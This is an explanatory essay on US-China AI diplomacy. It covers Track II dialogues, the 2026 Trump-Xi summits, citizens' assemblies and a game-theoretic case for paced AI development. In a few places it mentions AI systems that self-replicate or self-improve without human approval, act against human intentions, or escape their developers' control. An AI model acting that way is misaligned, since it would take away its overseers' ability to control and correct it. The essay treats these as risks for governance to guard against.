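A city can cancel its contract with a lab, and a parliament can pass a law the lab has to obey. Nobody has that kind of power over both the United States and China. If one of them breaks an agreement on AI, the other has to find out for itself and decide how to respond.

Secrecy makes cheating harder to detect. A lab might show its critics a release plan, but a government will rarely show a rival what its best military AI can do. The stakes are also higher, because a government that wrongly trusts its rival could lose a war.

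Rival states may also lack shared political principles to appeal to. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared the two announcements in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing. Mouffe's multipolar order would let each state keep its own principles, but it offers little help with dangers that states share.

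### How Track II dialogue works

In Track II dialogue, influential people from rival states meet unofficially, without speaking for their governments. Participants such as retired generals or scientists can explore an idea without committing anyone, whereas the other side may treat the same idea as an offer if an official negotiator raises it.

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, developed one of the best-known formats in the workshops he ran for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s. A typical workshop lasted two or three days and brought together three to six people from each side, such as politicians, journalists and academics.

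1. The facilitators meet each side separately and explain the rules. The talks are confidential, nobody has to reach an agreement, and participants try to analyse the conflict rather than decide who is to blame.
2. Each side describes its needs and fears, and the other asks questions until it understands them.
3. Together they look for solutions that would meet both sides' needs.
4. They discuss what would stop their own leaders and publics from accepting those solutions.
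5. They work out what each side could do to make acceptance easier for the other.

The Boston abortion talks did not look for solutions, whereas Kelman's participants did and then took the ideas home to people in power.

Other dialogues go on for years. In 1960 the American editor Norman Cousins started the Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between prominent Americans and Soviets. Harold Saunders, a former US diplomat, helped lead its work on regional conflicts from the early 1980s and drew on it to describe "sustained dialogue", in which the same people meet repeatedly and go through five stages: they decide to take part, map the problems and relationships, look for causes, plan a sequence of steps, and try to get them carried out. From 1993 Saunders and Russian colleagues used this approach during the civil war in Tajikistan.

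The Pugwash conferences relied more on technical expertise. The first took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes", sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors.

### What the talks achieved

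Many participants and some historians credit Pugwash and similar meetings with preparing the way for the 1963 partial nuclear test ban and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The scientists' unofficial proposal for black boxes reached a head of government but did not lead to the treaty they wanted. Within months of the conference, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy, offering to accept a few such stations. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections they also needed, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

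Missile defences are a similar case. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument that they would speed up the arms race. Five years later his government signed a treaty limiting them. American scientists had been making that argument to Soviet colleagues since the early 1960s, and it may have persuaded some of them. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, since missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the American system might turn out better than theirs.

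We cannot know how the Cold War would have gone without Pugwash, and much of the evidence about its influence comes from people who took part. Soviet scientists needed permission to attend, so some of their proposals may have come from their government. Better relations between governments can also lead to more dialogue and more treaties. In Tajikistan, the unofficial talks began a year before the official negotiations, and some participants later joined the official delegations, but the war's toll and pressure from neighbouring countries also pushed the parties towards their 1997 peace agreement. Kelman thought his workshops contributed modestly to the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israelis and Palestinians, which did not bring lasting peace.

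The safest conclusion is that Track II dialogue can supply ideas and experienced people once governments want a deal, but there is much less evidence that it can persuade governments to seek one.

### Unofficial dialogues on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest equivalent to Pugwash. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes their participants as leading scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The past dialogues listed on the IDAIS site include a first meeting in England in 2023, meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and one in Shanghai in July 2025.

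Each meeting produced a joint statement. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to prepare for emergencies together, including by reporting incidents. The Shanghai statement dealt with the risk that AI systems will act against human intentions. Some participants keep coming back, as Saunders recommended. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton as a signatory of those from Beijing and Venice.

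Other talks include more people with experience of defence and foreign policy. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Some scientific exchanges are larger. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers problems such as how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. States can agree to study that risk without agreeing on how much of it to accept.

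Governments have since done some of what these groups asked for. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, after five years of unofficial talks on military AI. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles the Venice proposal. But Washington and Moscow have had a crisis hotline since 1963, so officials could easily have thought of a channel themselves. No government has adopted the Beijing red lines as binding limits.

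The scientists at these meetings may also agree with one another more than with their own governments. Most came because they worry about extreme risks, so they are unlikely to disagree much about whether safety matters more than winning. A dialogue about that question should include people who want their country to lead, such as defence planners and industrial officials.

### What the governments have agreed

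Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI.

| Meeting | What the governments announced | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They would hold official talks on AI | What the talks would cover |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, November | Support for basic guardrails and for human involvement in military decisions | What either would require |

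China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for official talks with the United States on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). However, Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI guardrails in May (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences that the two governments published in September about their new dialogue. The Chinese version uses "AI", while the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the American term. Most researchers use that term only for AI far beyond human ability, so an agreement on "super intelligence incidents" could cover a faulty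 chatbot under Trump's definition but almost nothing under the researchers' definition.

The incident channel has the same problem. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, so they at least have a related process to build on.

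The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this human involvement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

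"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switched the system on that morning. An understanding this vague can still help leaders test each other's willingness to cooperate, but the two sides might interpret it differently in a crisis.

The two countries also disagree about where to negotiate. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In September, China's foreign ministry had said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

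The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes six months of consultations beforehand, with more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth.

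This difference in priorities is a reason to let people other than government delegates take part. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by research and civil society groups, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become central to international AI governance. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign argues in its white paper that decisions made without the people they affect will lack legitimacy and could provoke a backlash. After Geneva, the campaign published recommendations for including a citizens' track in the next Global Dialogue.

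### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and labs.

Some argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, a situation named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them would prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only if they expect someone else to leave. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

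If this is right, each country needs assurance that the other is slowing down too, rather than a world government to force them both. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party trusts. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could provide some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs have engaged and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds.

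Landemore had described a possible design a month earlier. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposed three stages:

1. AI companies ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should not do, and models write a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace it. The UN would be the natural convener.

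The result would not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it damage their reputations.

Landemore acknowledges that the first stage could be unrepresentative and that the models' values might distort the draft. A dispute between the United States and China raises a more specific problem, because the platforms she names (ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI) do not officially serve mainland China. Chinese companies would have to run the consultation there, and each government might distrust the part run by the other country's companies.

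A witness whom both governments trust would also be hard to find. In an assembly of 1,000 members allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers and doubt that Chinese members could safely criticise their own government. Giving the two countries equal numbers would reassure their governments but make the assembly less representative of humanity.

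A more limited task may suit an assembly better. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. Assemblies in both countries could do this without inspecting secret data centres or making decisions overnight.

### Is the race really a stag hunt?

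Whether assurance is enough depends on what each state wants. This made-up example compares a state that puts shared safety first with one that puts its own lead first. Higher numbers are better for the state concerned.

| Outcome | Safety first | Lead first |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pace | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival paces | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It paces and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

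Suppose the safety-first state thinks its rival will pace with probability q. On average it gets 4q points if it paces and 3q + 2(1 − q) points if it races. Pacing is better when

4q > q + 2,

which holds if q is above two-thirds. Inspections that raise its confidence from 50 to 80 percent would therefore change its decision. This is the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe.

If the lead-first state believes its rival will pace with probability q, it gets 3q + 2 points on average from racing and 4q from pacing, so racing is better whatever the value of q. Even if it were certain that its rival would pace, it would race and get 5 points instead of 4, so assurance alone can't change its decision.

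Two lead-first states would still prefer pacing together to racing together, so a penalty could deter cheating. For example, suppose they score these points every quarter for two years, and each would start racing permanently once it caught the other cheating. Pacing throughout earns 32 points. Cheating from the start for d quarters before the rival finds out earns 5d + 2(8 − d), or 16 + 3d. Cheating therefore earns fewer points than pacing if inspectors catch it within five quarters. Cheating near the end of the two years would earn more, because the rival would have little time to respond, so the agreement should not have a fixed end date. The penalty would also fail if a few months' lead were enough to win permanently.

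Some states might prefer an open race to joint pacing because they expect to win and care most about winning. Such a state has no reason to sign a pacing agreement. If it would still race after accepting its rival's forecasts of the danger, the two states disagree about ends. Otherwise, better evidence about the danger could still persuade it to negotiate.

The public record doesn't clearly show which of these descriptions fits the United States or China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI, wins". This sounds like a government that puts its lead first, although Trump also agreed to the incident channel. In the five polls Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded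 their questions differently, but the public may not rank safety and the national lead as its president does.

Chinese officials speak more favourably about joint governance. In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two visiting Americans that the countries should discuss global rules together (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts ...*, 2026). But a state that is behind has another reason to favour a joint slowdown, which would keep the gap from growing. Each side can read the other's interest in talks as weakness. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

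Cooperation in a stag hunt also gets harder with more players. If a slowdown depends on four other countries or companies keeping their word, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds that the safety-first state needs.

### A two-year process on pacing

Suppose two rival states, Arden and Belmar, are both building frontier AI, and Arden is six months ahead. Arden fears that pacing would let Belmar catch up in secret, while Belmar fears it would lock in Arden's lead. They agree to a two-year process.

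| Months | Activity | Official involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Private diagnosis of the dispute | Both governments know about it |
| 1–6 | An alert channel for AI incidents | Officials run it |
| 4–12 | Track II workshops | Both governments hear the results |
| 6–12 | A joint test of inspection methods | Both governments permit it at one neutral site |
| 12–18 | Negotiation | Officials negotiate |
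| 18–24 | A trial at real data centres | Officials and inspectors take part |

Facilitators first diagnose why the states disagree, because the reason determines what the rest of the process can achieve. They ask former officials, military experts and lab scientists from each side whether their state would slow AI development if it were sure its rival would too, and whether it would do so if it accepted the rival's estimate of the danger. These people can't commit their governments, but they can often answer more frankly than a minister.

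Officials should start on the alert channel at the same time. The channel is useful even if the states keep racing, because neither benefits from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for an attack. The officials agree on a few triggers, such as a model that escapes its developers' control, name the people who will answer alerts, and send a practice alert every month. A role-playing game could reveal gaps in the procedure, as long as each state writes its own objectives.

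The workshops follow Kelman's steps. Belmar's participants might say they could accept inspections if Arden's data centres faced the same ones. Arden's participants might say their parliament would reject any deal that gave Belmar advanced chips immediately. The two groups draft terms and identify the parts their own leaders would find hardest to defend.

Meanwhile, engineers from both sides run an adversarial collaboration on inspection. At a data centre in a neutral country, each team hides ten training runs among ordinary computing work, and the other team looks for them. If the inspectors find 18 of the 20 within three months, inspection is fast enough to deter cheating in the example above. But the test doesn't show whether inspectors could find a data centre they don't know exists, so the governments would also have to track chips and electricity use.

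Negotiations need official authority because they involve secret sites and export controls. In one possible deal, both states would admit inspectors and wait 60 days before using a new model in AI research, and Arden would release some chips to Belmar after each successful inspection. The two states can sign for different reasons. Arden may want to avoid losing control of its AI, while Belmar may mainly want to stop the gap from growing. Citizens' panels in each country could recommend in advance which emergencies would justify a longer halt, although neither panel could bind the other state.

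Some methods that work within a country would fail between two states. Neither state would publish a realistic plan for the other's red team to attack. A majority vote is useless with two voters, and adding voters would raise the question of who should get a vote. Separate rules for each state would not protect either from an AI system that escaped from the other's labs. A Track II meeting with no route to officials would also achieve little, however well the participants got on.

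The diagnosis might show that Arden would race even if it were sure of Belmar's restraint and accepted Belmar's view of the danger. The convener should then drop the pacing talks, unless Belmar can penalize Arden for racing. The two states could spend the remaining time on the alert channel, on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and on stopping terrorists from stealing dangerous models. They can agree on all of these even if both still want to win the race.
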